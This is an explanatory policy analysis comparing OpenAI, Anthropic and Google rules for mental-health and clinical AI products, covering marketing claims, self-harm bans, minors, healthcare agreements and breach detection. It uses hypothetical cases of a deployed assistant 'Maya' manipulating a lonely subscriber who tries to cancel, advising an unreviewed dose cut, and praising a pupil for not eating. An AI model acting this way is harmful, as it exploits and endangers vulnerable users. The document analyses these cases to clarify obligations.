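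The case was still in progress in August 2026, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026). In October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, citing serious legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (*Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів*). That month, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) traces the states' investigation to a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit that came before the groups complained.

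The company then planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The sale could give the buyer conversations that therapist characters had promised to keep confidential.

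### Five marketing lines

The table applies the policies to five lines that the company behind Maya might put on its website. It assumes Maya has no licence, the company has never run a trial or compared Maya with a psychologist, and two licensed psychologists designed the exercises. The verdicts are interpretations, and the verdicts under Google's policy assume Maya's company knows when a claim is false.

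| Marketing line | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maya is a licensed therapist." | Breach of the credentials rule | Breach, as misrepresenting credentials | Breach, as a misleading claim of expertise |
| "Meet Maya, your AI therapist." | **Unclear**: may imply a credential | Probably complies | Probably complies |
| "The skill of a clinical psychologist, day or night." | **Unclear**: may imply a credential or amount to deceit | Probably a breach, as misleading health information | Probably a breach, as a misleading claim of expertise |
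| "Clinically proven to reduce depression." | Breach, as deceit | Breach, as misleading health information | Breach, as a deceptive action |
| "Exercises designed by licensed psychologists." | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The line about a psychologist's skill is difficult for OpenAI because the business deploying Maya could say it was comparing abilities, not credentials. Many readers would still assume that Maya had a psychologist's training. "Maya teaches techniques that psychologists use" would avoid the problem, if it is true.

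The line about the exercises complies because it describes licensed people and what they did. If the psychologists had only read the finished exercises and let the business use their names, the line would mislead people about health advice, even though both psychologists were licensed.

The company could make the line about depression true by running a good trial and reporting the result accurately. None of the three developers' rules on deception would then prohibit the claim. But an app shown to reduce depression looks much more like treatment than wellness content, so the same evidence would make it harder for the company to avoid Anthropic's requirement for human review.

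## What do the policies require for suicide risk and for minors?

People who believe an app treats depression may also turn to it when they are thinking about suicide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid businesses to use their models to facilitate self-harm. But none of their usage policies requires an app to recognise that a user is in crisis, show them a helpline or alert a person. OpenAI comes closest in its guidance on products for under-18s, where it suggests "escalation paths for high-risk interactions". Google doesn't allow products for under-18s on its Gemini API.

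### Bans on encouraging self-harm

Anthropic has the most detailed ban, which covers promoting, facilitating or glamorising suicide or self-harm, including asking for methods or for ways to hide the behaviour. It also has a similar ban for eating disorders. OpenAI forbids promoting or facilitating "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating", and used the same words in its October 2025 policy. Google bans content that "facilitates self-harm" and mentions neither suicide nor eating disorders.

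These differences matter mostly in borderline cases. "Disordered eating" usually includes harmful habits that fall short of a diagnosable illness, so OpenAI's ban is probably wider than Anthropic's. Google's ban surely covers help with suicide, but it may not cover a story that makes suicide seem noble without helping anyone attempt it. Such a story would count as glamorising suicide under Anthropic's policy and could count as promoting it under OpenAI's. Google may also make exceptions for educational or artistic content.

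Anthropic also bans content that promotes harmful ideals of body weight or shape, for instance by treating weight as a measure of a person's worth or discipline. An AI weight-loss coach that needs no clinician because it offers only wellness content would probably still breach this policy if it told a subscriber that her lower weight proved her discipline. OpenAI's explicit rule against body-shaming applies only to minors.

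Read literally, Anthropic's policy is broken when a suicidal subscriber asks a mood app about suicide methods, because Anthropic counts subscribers as "users" and gives soliciting methods as an example of a breach. The commercial terms make the deployer answerable for that breach. The ban has no exception for people at risk, though Anthropic presumably doesn't want to punish a business because someone in despair asked its app a question. A deployer that banned these subscribers to protect its contract would cut them off when they most needed help.

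### Manipulation and exploitation

A business can also harm a vulnerable person without mentioning self-harm. Suppose a lonely subscriber tries to cancel, and Maya tells her that it will be heartbroken and that nobody else understands her. OpenAI forbids using its services to manipulate people or "exploit people's vulnerabilities". That rule probably covers this message, whatever the company intended.

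Anthropic bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". Maya's message is plainly manipulative, but showing that it impaired the subscriber's ability to decide is harder. Anthropic also bans deceptive techniques meant to cause emotional harm, though the company selling the subscription could reply that it only wanted her to keep paying. Another ban covers exploiting people based on their age, disability or circumstances, but its examples are financial, such as predatory lending.

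Google has no general ban on manipulation. It would have to treat the message as a deceptive action or as abuse.

### The missing duty to respond to a crisis

An app can comply with all these bans and still be useless in an emergency. If a user writes that she wants to die, the app can answer "I can't discuss that" and close the chat. A developer would have to impose a positive duty to prevent this, such as detecting the crisis, showing a helpline or bringing in a person. A helpline number is easy to display, but detection needs testing, and bringing in a person requires someone on call.

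Some laws on companion chatbots require a crisis protocol. A general usage policy could reasonably omit this requirement, because the policy also applies to makers of coding assistants and tax tools, who have little reason to run a crisis service. But Anthropic already has extra rules for narrower groups of products, including consumer-facing chatbots, and could have added a rule requiring a crisis protocol for wellbeing apps.

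Anthropic and OpenAI provide crisis support in their own products. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that Claude may show helplines in a banner or its replies, and may offer a digital safety plan. Anthropic developed this guidance with ThroughLine and the peer-support service Koko. OpenAI also works with ThroughLine to show people local helplines. Anthropic designs Claude to stay supportive with people in distress and to encourage them to seek human support.

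A mood app may inherit some of this behaviour from the model's training, but the banner is part of Anthropic's own interface, so the deployer would presumably have to build one.

### When the review rules get in the way

Anthropic's human review requirement can make an automated crisis response harder to design. An app may show a helpline number to everyone, or to anyone whose message contains a phrase from a list, without human review, because Anthropic exempts general information and fixed rules. But a list of phrases will miss people who express despair indirectly and will flag people quoting a song.

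A model that reads the whole conversation would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But if it tells the user how serious their risk is, it has arguably assessed their mental health, and a qualified person must review the message before the user sees it. The deployer can reduce this problem by having the model decide only whether to show a helpline or alert a counsellor. If the model also decides which alerts the counsellor should answer first, it may be setting triage priority, which Anthropic also lists as high-risk.

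Read literally, OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions requires human review before an app calls an ambulance, with no exception for emergencies. Waiting for review could be dangerous, although a mistaken call could also send an ambulance crew to someone who was never at risk.

### What Anthropic asks of products for minors

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* confirms that the company restricts its own consumer services to adults. However, Anthropic has let businesses build products for minors on its API since 2024, when it gave tutoring and test preparation as examples of the benefits. These products must follow guidelines that Anthropic publishes in a support article, which lists the following safeguards:

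- age verification, so that only the intended users can get in
- moderation and filtering of harmful or inappropriate content
- monitoring and reporting, to "identify and address potential issues"
- educational resources for minors on using the product safely
- a child-safety system prompt (standing instructions that steer the model), if Anthropic provides one

Businesses must also tell users that they are interacting with an AI. They must comply with the law on children's safety and privacy, and should state publicly that they do. Anthropic's example of such a law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law on collecting data from children under 13.

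It's unclear how many of the listed safeguards are compulsory. Anthropic tells businesses in its usage policy that they "must comply" with the guidelines, but it mostly uses "should" in the guidelines. Anthropic says in its guidance for developers that it "requires" these safeguards, then calls them "a range of possible measures" in the next sentence.

Under the enforcement terms, a business seems free to choose its safeguards until Anthropic asks for a particular one. Anthropic audits businesses periodically and may ask one with a high violation rate to add safeguards. It may suspend or close the account if the business refuses or the violation rate stays high. None of the listed safeguards mentions suicide, helplines or eating disorders.

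### OpenAI's teen protections

OpenAI has bans that apply specifically to under-18s. Businesses may not use its models to:

- expose minors to age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm
- promote unhealthy dieting or exercise to them
- shame or stigmatise their appearance or body type
- promote or facilitate dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods
- engage in underage sexual or violent role-play

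OpenAI describes its November 2026 changes to protections for children and teens as clarifications. The rule on dieting is relevant to wellbeing apps because a deployer can break it without promoting anything as serious as disordered eating.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also requires businesses that serve minors to take "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and age-appropriate. OpenAI suggests explaining to minors how to use AI responsibly, filtering content, monitoring conversations and, where appropriate, checking users' ages. Monitoring may include escalation paths for high-risk interactions, but these are only an example of a reasonable step, so a business could argue that it had taken other steps instead. That would be hard to defend for an app that invites teenagers to talk about their feelings.

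OpenAI also lists best practices, which include taking "appropriate action" when a business identifies a risk to a young user. Another is to use OpenAI's latest flagship models, because they have the newest safety protections. Using these models could raise costs for a school supplier that had planned to use a cheaper one.

Businesses should not process the personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, without first setting up zero data retention, which means that OpenAI doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. A deployer that later needed to find out how its app had handled a crisis would therefore have to rely on its own records.

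OpenAI may audit businesses against this guidance and warn those that fail to show compliance. It may suspend or terminate their API access for repeated or serious failures, and it has already suspended one toy maker.

OpenAI's other material on teenagers is either optional for deployers or about its own chatbot. OpenAI offers ready-made teen-safety policies that developers can adapt, but calls them a starting point and recommends combining them with other safeguards. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17.

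### Google's age limit

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the API in any website or app directed towards under-18s or "likely to be accessed" by them. The second condition could apply to a mood app that isn't aimed at teenagers. If the app advertises help with exam stress, for example, its developer would struggle to argue that under-18s were unlikely to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI refer to products that "serve" minors but do not explain whether this includes an app for adults that some teenagers download.

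The same terms prohibit using the API to provide medical advice. They do not govern direct use of Google Cloud, so a business that gets Gemini models there needs to check the Google Cloud terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for under-18s | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Not allowed |
| Age checks | Recommended | Where the law requires them or the use calls for them | Not applicable |
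| Monitoring | Recommended | Suggested, with escalation paths | Not applicable |
| Helpline | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not applicable |
| Data of children under 13 | Follow the law | Zero data retention first | Not applicable |

### A pupil who has stopped eating

Suppose a small company supplies a wellbeing app to a school. At ten o'clock one night, a 16-year-old pupil tells the app that she has stopped eating. She might have an eating disorder, or she might be ill, anxious or short of money for food. The table gives an interpretation of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules would apply to six possible responses. It omits Google because the supplier could not offer this app through the Gemini API.

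| The app's response | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Praises her self-control | Breach | Breach |
| Says "I can't discuss that" and ends the chat | Breaks no ban | Breaks no ban, but may fall short of the guidance if nobody follows up |
| Listens, gives a helpline number and suggests telling an adult she trusts | Complies | Complies |
| Tells her she probably has anorexia | Breach unless a qualified person reviewed the reply first | Probably a breach unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved |
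| Alerts a school counsellor, who reads the chat and contacts her | Complies | Complies, and fits the guidance best |
| Emails her parents automatically | **Unclear**: depends partly on privacy law | **Unclear**: may be a high-stakes action without human review |

The pupil might then ask the app to help her hide this from her mother. Helping her would probably count as facilitating an eating disorder or disordered eating, which both developers forbid. The app could refuse without telling anyone, because neither developer requires the company to inform her parents or the school. The school may have its own safeguarding duties.

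To alert the counsellor, the app has to detect that the pupil may be in danger, which could mean inferring how she feels. OpenAI bans inferring emotions in educational settings unless it is necessary for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic has a similar ban that isn't limited to schools or workplaces. A crisis alert fits the safety exception, but a weekly chart of every pupil's mood for their teachers probably doesn't.

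Anthropic also permits analysis that people have consented to, so the company might ask pupils to opt in to the mood chart. Their consent would mean little if the school required everyone to use the app. OpenAI's ban has no exception for consent.

An alert also needs someone to receive it, and at ten at night the counsellor is probably at home. OpenAI does not specify who should receive escalated alerts or how quickly they must respond, so the company deploying the assistant could claim to have an escalation path even if nobody read the pupil's message until Monday.

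## What extra terms apply to products sold for clinical use?

A hospital that buys an AI assistant for its staff usually accepts extra terms for that product, which can be stricter than the developer's usage policy. For example, OpenAI doesn't let hospitals use ChatGPT for Healthcare to read scans, even if a radiologist checks the result. OpenAI and Anthropic also require a business associate agreement (BAA) before a hospital or clinic may put patient data covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, into their products. The documents attached to these agreements contain further rules on who may use the assistant and for what.

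### ChatGPT for Healthcare

Under OpenAI's service terms, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify the information it provides and exercise independent professional judgement about each patient, "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They also may not use it to analyse medical images, or patterns and signals from "signal acquisition systems or in vitro diagnostic devices". OpenAI's examples are genomic sequences and ECG waveforms, which record the heart's electrical activity.

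The ban on signals can affect mental-health care. Some psychiatric drugs disturb the heart's rhythm, so a psychiatrist may order an ECG before prescribing one. The ban forbids her to upload the trace and ask whether it looks normal. If a cardiologist has written a report, she can probably paste in the text and ask how it affects her choice of drug, because the cardiologist has already analysed the signal. It is less clear whether the ban covers blood tests, because a laboratory measures a patient's lithium level with an in vitro diagnostic device. But OpenAI's examples are raw data, so she can probably ask about a single number in a lab report.

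She must then reach her own decision. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT for Healthcare Use Restrictions* infers that hospitals have to train their staff in independent judgement and document it, but the clause requires neither. It also doesn't require the psychiatrist to form an opinion before she reads the output. Given how often doctors in the automation bias trials accepted wrong suggestions, she could sincerely believe she had used her own judgement and still have accepted the model's mistake.

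The clause applies only to ChatGPT for Healthcare, so it doesn't bind a company that builds its own clinical tool on the API. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for individual US clinicians that it announced in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Users must have a licence that OpenAI's verification provider can check, and they accept a separate services agreement. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists reasoning through possible diagnoses as a common use and says that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions.

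### OpenAI's business associate agreement

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits using the company's services with protected health information (patient data that HIPAA covers) without a business associate agreement (BAA). ChatGPT Business and the consumer versions of ChatGPT are not eligible for one. A therapist therefore can't paste a patient's notes into ChatGPT Plus, even if she checks the reply.

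A BAA doesn't cover every feature of an eligible product. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* excludes "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats. A clinic's administrator can switch this feature on, but staff may not use it with patient data.

The BAA comes with a healthcare addendum that contains clinical rules as well as privacy rules. In the November 2024 edition, OpenAI requires a customer that uses its services for healthcare activities to:

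- test them for accuracy in its own use cases
- allow only people with the necessary training and licences to use the services or their output for those activities
- tell any healthcare organisation it supplies about the output's limitations
- never present the service or its output as the work of a human

OpenAI has since renamed the document, so a hospital should check these duties against the copy it signs. The addendum's scope also seems to have narrowed. An older copy of the service terms on ConductAtlas applied the addendum to any use of ChatGPT for Healthcare, but the current terms apply it only to the extent that the customer sends patient data through the service. The addendum may therefore not cover staff who ask only general research questions.

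The testing duty doesn't specify a method, a number of cases or a minimum accuracy. A clinic that tried the model on ten old case notes could say it had tested the model. For a tool that summarises therapy sessions, a more useful test would include notes in which the patient mentions suicide only briefly, because leaving this out of the summary could do serious harm.

The rule against presenting output as human is stricter than anything in OpenAI's usage policies. A message signed "From Dr Osei" probably complies with those policies even if a model wrote it, but if her clinic has signed this addendum and the message draws on patient data, the signature could be a breach.

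These rules are awkward for a clinic that wants its patients to use the assistant. OpenAI's HIPAA guide forbids customers from creating patient accounts directly on OpenAI's services. A clinic can apparently avoid this by building an app on the API and giving patients accounts there. But the 2024 addendum restricts healthcare activities to people with the required licences. A chatbot that books appointments should be allowed, since booking requires no licence. If the chatbot gives medical advice, the addendum could be read as requiring a licensed person to use it on the patient's behalf.

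API customers also need a special arrangement for storing data. The 2024 addendum allowed only zero data retention, but the 2026 guide allows several alternatives. One of them lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag, which makes breaches easier to detect.

The addendum also limits what a hospital can recover from OpenAI. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment a patient receives, and caps its total liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees, whichever is greater. The cap exceeds $1 million only for customers that pay more than about $333,000 a year.

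### Anthropic's healthcare terms

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* have no healthcare clause. Anthropic offers a business associate agreement (BAA) to healthcare providers, insurers and their suppliers, according to its help article *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. The owner of an organisation's account can accept the BAA with a click, but can't reverse the decision in the settings. The article limits patient data to certain features and doesn't mention limits on clinical use.

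Anthropic's implementation guide, which it shares on request, contains more detailed rules. Two vendors have published summaries of the version dated 16 July 2026, BastionGPT in *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* (Spencer, 2026) and Aptible in *Claude's HIPAA BAA and what it doesn't cover* (Steinlin). Both sell ways to use Claude with patient data, so they benefit if Anthropic's own terms sound burdensome.

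The two vendors' summaries mostly agree. Customers that use Claude for work such as charting, billing or clinical research must test its accuracy in their own use cases, confirm the use is lawful, and restrict it to trained people with the necessary licences. These terms closely resemble those in OpenAI's 2024 addendum. Both vendors also report that data submitted in breach of the guide doesn't count as protected health information under Anthropic's contract. HIPAA would still protect the data, as Spencer points out, but the clinic might lose the contractual protection it thought it had.

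The vendors disagree about whether Claude may be used for diagnosis and treatment. Steinlin lists both as prohibited uses. Spencer reports that the guide says Claude "should" not be used for them, which he reads as a caution. He also reports that it bans communicating with patients or their families through the services. His account is probably more reliable on this point because he discusses the exact word. A clinic would still be wise to ask Anthropic before treating the wording as only a caution.

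The ban on communicating with patients could matter more to a mental-health business than the limits on diagnosis. Steinlin says the restrictions apply to Claude Enterprise, while Spencer says they apply to all the services the BAA covers, including the API. If Spencer is right, a clinic couldn't run a Claude-based chat for its patients under a BAA with Anthropic, even if a clinician approved every reply. Anthropic's usage policy would allow that chat.

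In its January 2026 launch post for Claude for Healthcare, Anthropic suggests using Claude to sort patients' messages and identify those that need immediate attention. This doesn't require Claude to write to patients, so it seems compatible with the ban. But it is triage, so the usage policy's review requirement applies.

The terms also depend on when a clinic signed its BAA. BAAs signed before 2 December 2025 cover only the API, and both vendors say these agreements require zero data retention. Anthropic can designate some models as "Covered Models" and may keep their prompts and outputs for safety reviews, regardless of its agreement with the customer. Spencer and Steinlin both report that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are incompatible with zero data retention, so a clinic with an older BAA apparently can't use them with patient data.

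### Google's terms

The Gemini API's ban on medical advice doesn't extend to direct use of Google Cloud, which has its own terms. These include a business associate agreement (BAA), which Google applies when customers handle protected health information through a service the agreement covers. A BAA sets out how the supplier may handle patient data, but a hospital still has to check whether the other terms allow its clinical use. The same applies to clinical products from Microsoft and Amazon.

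The prohibited use policy for Google's open health models bans automated decisions in healthcare, with no exception for decisions a human supervises. A hospital that ranked its waiting list with one of these models might break this policy even if a nurse supervised the system. Google's general policy bans only harmful decisions made without supervision. The health models' ban appears under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so the hospital could argue that it wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though Google probably didn't mean to exempt honest automation.

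That policy doesn't ban analysing medical images, and Google designed some of the models to do this. It doesn't require accuracy testing either, but deployers also have to follow the models' separate terms of use.

| Terms | What they bar | What the customer or clinician must do | Accuracy testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare | Analysing medical images and signals | Verify the output and use independent judgement | Not mentioned |
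| OpenAI's healthcare addendum, 2024 edition | Presenting output as human | Restrict healthcare activities to people with any necessary licence | Required |
| Anthropic's implementation guide, according to Spencer and Steinlin | Communicating with patients; **unclear** for diagnosis and treatment | Restrict healthcare work to people with any necessary licence | Required |
| Google's prohibited use policy for open health models | Automated healthcare decisions and unlicensed practice | Nothing specific | Not mentioned |

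### Why the limits resemble medical-device law

OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT for Healthcare closely match a test in US medical-device law. Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from device regulation. Software that analyses medical images, or signals from the types of equipment OpenAI lists, can't qualify for the exemption. The clinician must also be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

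The similarity suggests OpenAI wants to keep the product within this exemption, but this is an interpretation, since OpenAI doesn't explain the limits in its service terms. ConductAtlas also suggests that the ban on images and signals may be meant to keep the product out of regulated device categories. OpenAI comes closest to confirming this in the 2024 addendum, where it says its services "are not intended to be used in a manner that constitutes a medical device".

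The exemption covers recommendations to professionals but not to patients, which may also be a reason to keep patients out of clinical products. Steinlin notes that HIPAA doesn't require Anthropic's restrictions and believes they mainly protect the company from claims resembling malpractice suits. Both explanations could be true. A developer might also ban image analysis because its model isn't good enough at it.

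OpenAI's marketing is harder to reconcile with its general statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. When it launched its healthcare products, OpenAI (2026) said that ChatGPT for Healthcare helps clinicians reason through cases "so patients get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner". It illustrated the announcement with a table of possible diagnoses and their likelihoods, and cited a study with Penda Health in which a clinical assistant built on its models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors.

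The disclaimer covers use "in" diagnosis, which seems to include helping a doctor compare possible diagnoses, though OpenAI could sensibly reply that the clinician makes the diagnosis and the product only supports her. A hospital could reasonably ask OpenAI to state in the contract which advertised uses it permits.

### The developers' own health products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic announced consumer health features four days later, according to Epstein Becker Green. ChatGPT Health lets people upload medical records and connect services such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal (Axios, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026). US subscribers to Anthropic's Pro and Max plans can connect their lab results and health records. Claude can then summarise their medical history, explain test results in plain language and look for patterns in the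 data.

Both developers offer these features as a source of information. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy* describes helping people learn about health topics and prepare for medical visits. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health should "support, not replace medical care", according to MediaPost's commentary *Healthcare AI*. Its author worries that people won't double-check the answers. Anthropic says it designed Claude to include disclaimers where relevant, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals for personal guidance.

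By default, OpenAI doesn't train its main models on connected medical records or conversations in ChatGPT Health, and Anthropic says it doesn't train on users' health data. But HIPAA doesn't generally protect information that people give these chatbots themselves. Privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford told Axios that the law covers data held by healthcare providers, insurers and certain others. A patient may therefore upload her own psychiatric record to ChatGPT Health, but the law bars her psychiatrist from putting the same record into a consumer version of ChatGPT.

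The alleged double standard concerns advice. Suppose a woman with low mood uploads a blood test that suggests an underactive thyroid and asks whether this could explain it. ChatGPT Health can tell her that thyroid problems sometimes cause low mood and that she should discuss the result with her doctor. If a small company's app gives the same answer using OpenAI's API, the company must consider whether the tailored-advice rule requires it to involve a licensed professional.

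The developers can answer that explaining a test result is information, not care. That is reasonable for the thyroid answer, but it would also protect the small company, because OpenAI's rule doesn't cover general information from anyone. If the answer is medical advice, OpenAI's own product gives it without the professional that OpenAI requires other businesses to involve. The same written distinction between information and advice applies to both products, but the company risks losing access to the model if it misjudges that distinction, while OpenAI can't breach a contract with itself. Both would still have to comply with the law.

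Anthropic is more open to the charge because its review requirement, read literally, also covers individual subscribers. A subscriber who connects her lab results and asks Claude what is wrong with her has no one reviewing the answer. Claude may keep its answer general and suggest she see a doctor, as Anthropic intends. But a business that relied on the same safeguards would break Anthropic's policy whenever its app gave unreviewed medical advice, even if every reply carried a disclaimer.

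A better argument for treating deployers differently is that a developer can test its own health product as a whole and correct it when it goes wrong, but can't do this for every app built on its models. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 600,000 of its models' outputs. A deployer might undo some of that work by telling the model to sound certain or never to mention doctors. A small deployer may also have no clinical staff who would notice the problem.

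This argument justifies stricter rules for untested products, but the developers don't relax them for products that have passed a good test. A company that ran a careful trial of its thyroid explainer would still need to involve a professional if the answers counted as licensed advice, unless OpenAI granted it an individual exception. OpenAI doesn't publish what evidence would qualify a company for an exception.

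## How do developers detect breaches by deployers?

Developers detect breaches mainly by running automated checks on the text that passes through their models and having staff look at some of what the checks flag. This can catch an app that encourages self-harm, because the breach takes place in the conversation. Most duties specific to health products concern things outside the conversation, such as a clinician's review or a label on a screen. Developers usually learn that a business has breached one of these duties only if somebody reports it.

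### From an automated flag to a question for the customer

Suppose Maya tells a subscriber to halve her dose of an antidepressant, and no clinician has read the message. The developer can first detect this while the model is answering. Anthropic describes its classifiers on its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices. They sort text into categories to find potential violations of its usage policy. Some check prompts and replies as they pass and can block harmful content. OpenAI also uses classifiers, and by default its abuse-monitoring logs may hold their results along with the prompts and replies.

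Maya's message might not trigger any of these checks. Both developers allow advice about doses if the right person is involved, so a classifier that flagged all dosing advice would also flag messages from the drafting tools that psychiatrists use. The hub's detailed accounts of Anthropic's detection methods cover child safety, elections and extremism, but not how it checks for human review.

If a classifier flags the chat, the developer can keep it for longer. According to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic may store flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A developer can learn little from one flag about a business with thousands of subscribers, since some of them will mention suicide however well the app works. Repeated flags are more informative. Anthropic also investigates abuse that may involve several accounts,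 and compares patterns of use with outside data on threats.

A person may then read the conversation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, for the company's most capable models, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. In Maya's case, the reviewer would see the advice about the dose but wouldn't know whether a clinician had approved it.

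Google also combines automated systems with human review. Its enforcement page gives examples of what Google looks for, including illegal activity, attempts to get around safety protections, and fraud. Unsupervised healthcare decisions are not among the examples. The page is written for account holders, so it's unclear how Google would examine a business that serves thousands of people through one account.

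Outside reports are probably the best evidence of whether deployers meet their health duties. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful output by email and through feedback buttons in its own products. Its staff also watch public forums, and an outside contractor searches public sources for signs of abuse. OpenAI also accepts reports of misuse. But a subscriber who notices that Maya has no AI label may not know which company to contact, because neither developer requires the app to name the model it uses.

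Finally, the developer can ask the deployer what happened. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies don't set out a procedure for this or impose a general duty to answer, although a customer's own agreement might. Ignoring the question would still be risky, because OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people.

### Which breaches show up in the traffic?

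The developer receives whatever the app sends to the model. That normally includes the deployer's standing instructions, so the developer could find an instruction telling the assistant to deny being an AI before any subscriber asks whether it is one. The developer doesn't receive the app's screen design, the clinic's staff rota or letters mailed to patients. The table is an interpretation of what evidence would reveal each kind of breach.

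| Obligation | Evidence of a breach | Visible in API traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Not facilitating self-harm or eating disorders | The conversation | Yes |
| Not claiming that the assistant is human | Instructions to the model, or its replies | Yes, if the claim is in the chat |
| Not claiming that the assistant holds a licence | The chat, the app's website or its advertisements | Only in the chat |
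| Showing a chatbot notice | A screenshot or a test account | Only if the model writes the notice |
| Telling a patient that AI helped produce advice | The message or letter she received | Usually not |
| Reviewing advice before delivery | Review records and staff accounts | Not directly |
| Using a qualified reviewer | Staff records and licence registers | No |
| Advertising results truthfully | The advertisement and the trial data | Not unless the model helped write the advertisement |
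| Testing accuracy before clinical use | Test records | Usually not |
| Following up a teenager's crisis message | Alert records and the on-call rota | The message, but not the follow-up |

The timing of messages can sometimes suggest that no clinician is reviewing the assistant's advice. In a live chat, each new request to the model usually includes the earlier messages. If the subscriber's answer to Maya's dose advice reaches the model 15 seconds after Maya wrote it, a clinician could hardly have reviewed the advice first. Thousands of such exchanges would be good evidence that the app had no review at all. A long gap wouldn't show that a review took place, since the subscriber may just have replied late. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes looking for this pattern.

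A missing notice is easier to find, because an employee of the developer could open an account with the app and look at the screen without reading anyone else's conversations. The consumer groups that complained about Character.AI's therapist characters gathered much of their evidence by talking to the characters. Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention routine checks of this kind in their accounts of monitoring, though nothing seems to prevent the companies from doing them.

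Developers can also build some rules into the API so that they don't have to detect breaches of them. When an organisation has enabled Anthropic's settings for patient data, the API rejects most requests that use features outside the business associate agreement (BAA), according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The API can check which feature a request uses, but it can't check in the same way whether Dr Osei has a licence.

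### Does patient data require zero data retention?

HIPAA doesn't generally require a supplier to delete patient data immediately, although zero data retention is often associated with healthcare. The developers' own rules have also become more flexible.

OpenAI has relaxed the zero data retention requirement in its 2024 healthcare addendum. OpenAI (2026) accepted Modified Abuse Monitoring as an alternative in a list of eligible API features posted in January. This option keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs but lets other features store it for the app's use. In its current help article, OpenAI asks for "Modified Retention" unless it specifies otherwise.

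Anthropic doesn't require zero data retention for its current HIPAA-ready API. A clinic instead needs a signed business associate agreement (BAA) and the patient-data settings, which add safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. But when a customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with an API key, the BAA applies only if zero data retention is on. Some clinics with older agreements also need zero data retention.

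Anthropic describes its default data retention slightly differently in two documents. In one, it says it deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days. In the other, it says it doesn't retain conversation content by default except for designated models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic deletes most content well before 30 days, but a deployer can't tell from them how long a particular chat would remain available to an investigator.

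### What the developer can still check

The classifiers still run under zero data retention. OpenAI's existing checks run on each interaction, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat, the company may also keep the chat's contents for up to two years, even under zero data retention or the patient-data settings.

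OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that OpenAI staff can't review customer content under zero data retention, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It also says that checking interactions one at a time can miss some misuse that becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

A mental-health app's assistant, Maya, might congratulate a subscriber each week on eating a little less. Each message might seem harmless, but together they could encourage an eating disorder. A check on a single request could detect the pattern if the app included the earlier weeks' messages. If the app sent only that day's chat, the pattern would be much harder to detect.

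OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing to look for such patterns without showing the content to its staff. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, automated systems check related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI began testing the feature with early customers before a rollout planned for September 2026, and its data documentation now lists it as an option.

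An alert that doesn't include the conversation is less useful in mental health than in most fields. "Self-harm, high severity" could mean that an app encouraged a suicidal person, or that the person asked for help and the app responded well. A good crisis service might generate more alerts than a bad companion app. OpenAI can find out what happened only if the customer voluntarily shares the conversation.

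OpenAI can also withdraw the usual privacy controls from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then store the customer's content encrypted, with no human review unless the law requires it. Where necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Customers with a BAA can use eligible parts of the API for patient data under either arrangement, so a BAA doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's staff will never see a conversation.

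| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What the developer's staff may see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI's logs, usually for up to 30 days | Prompts, replies and classifier results |
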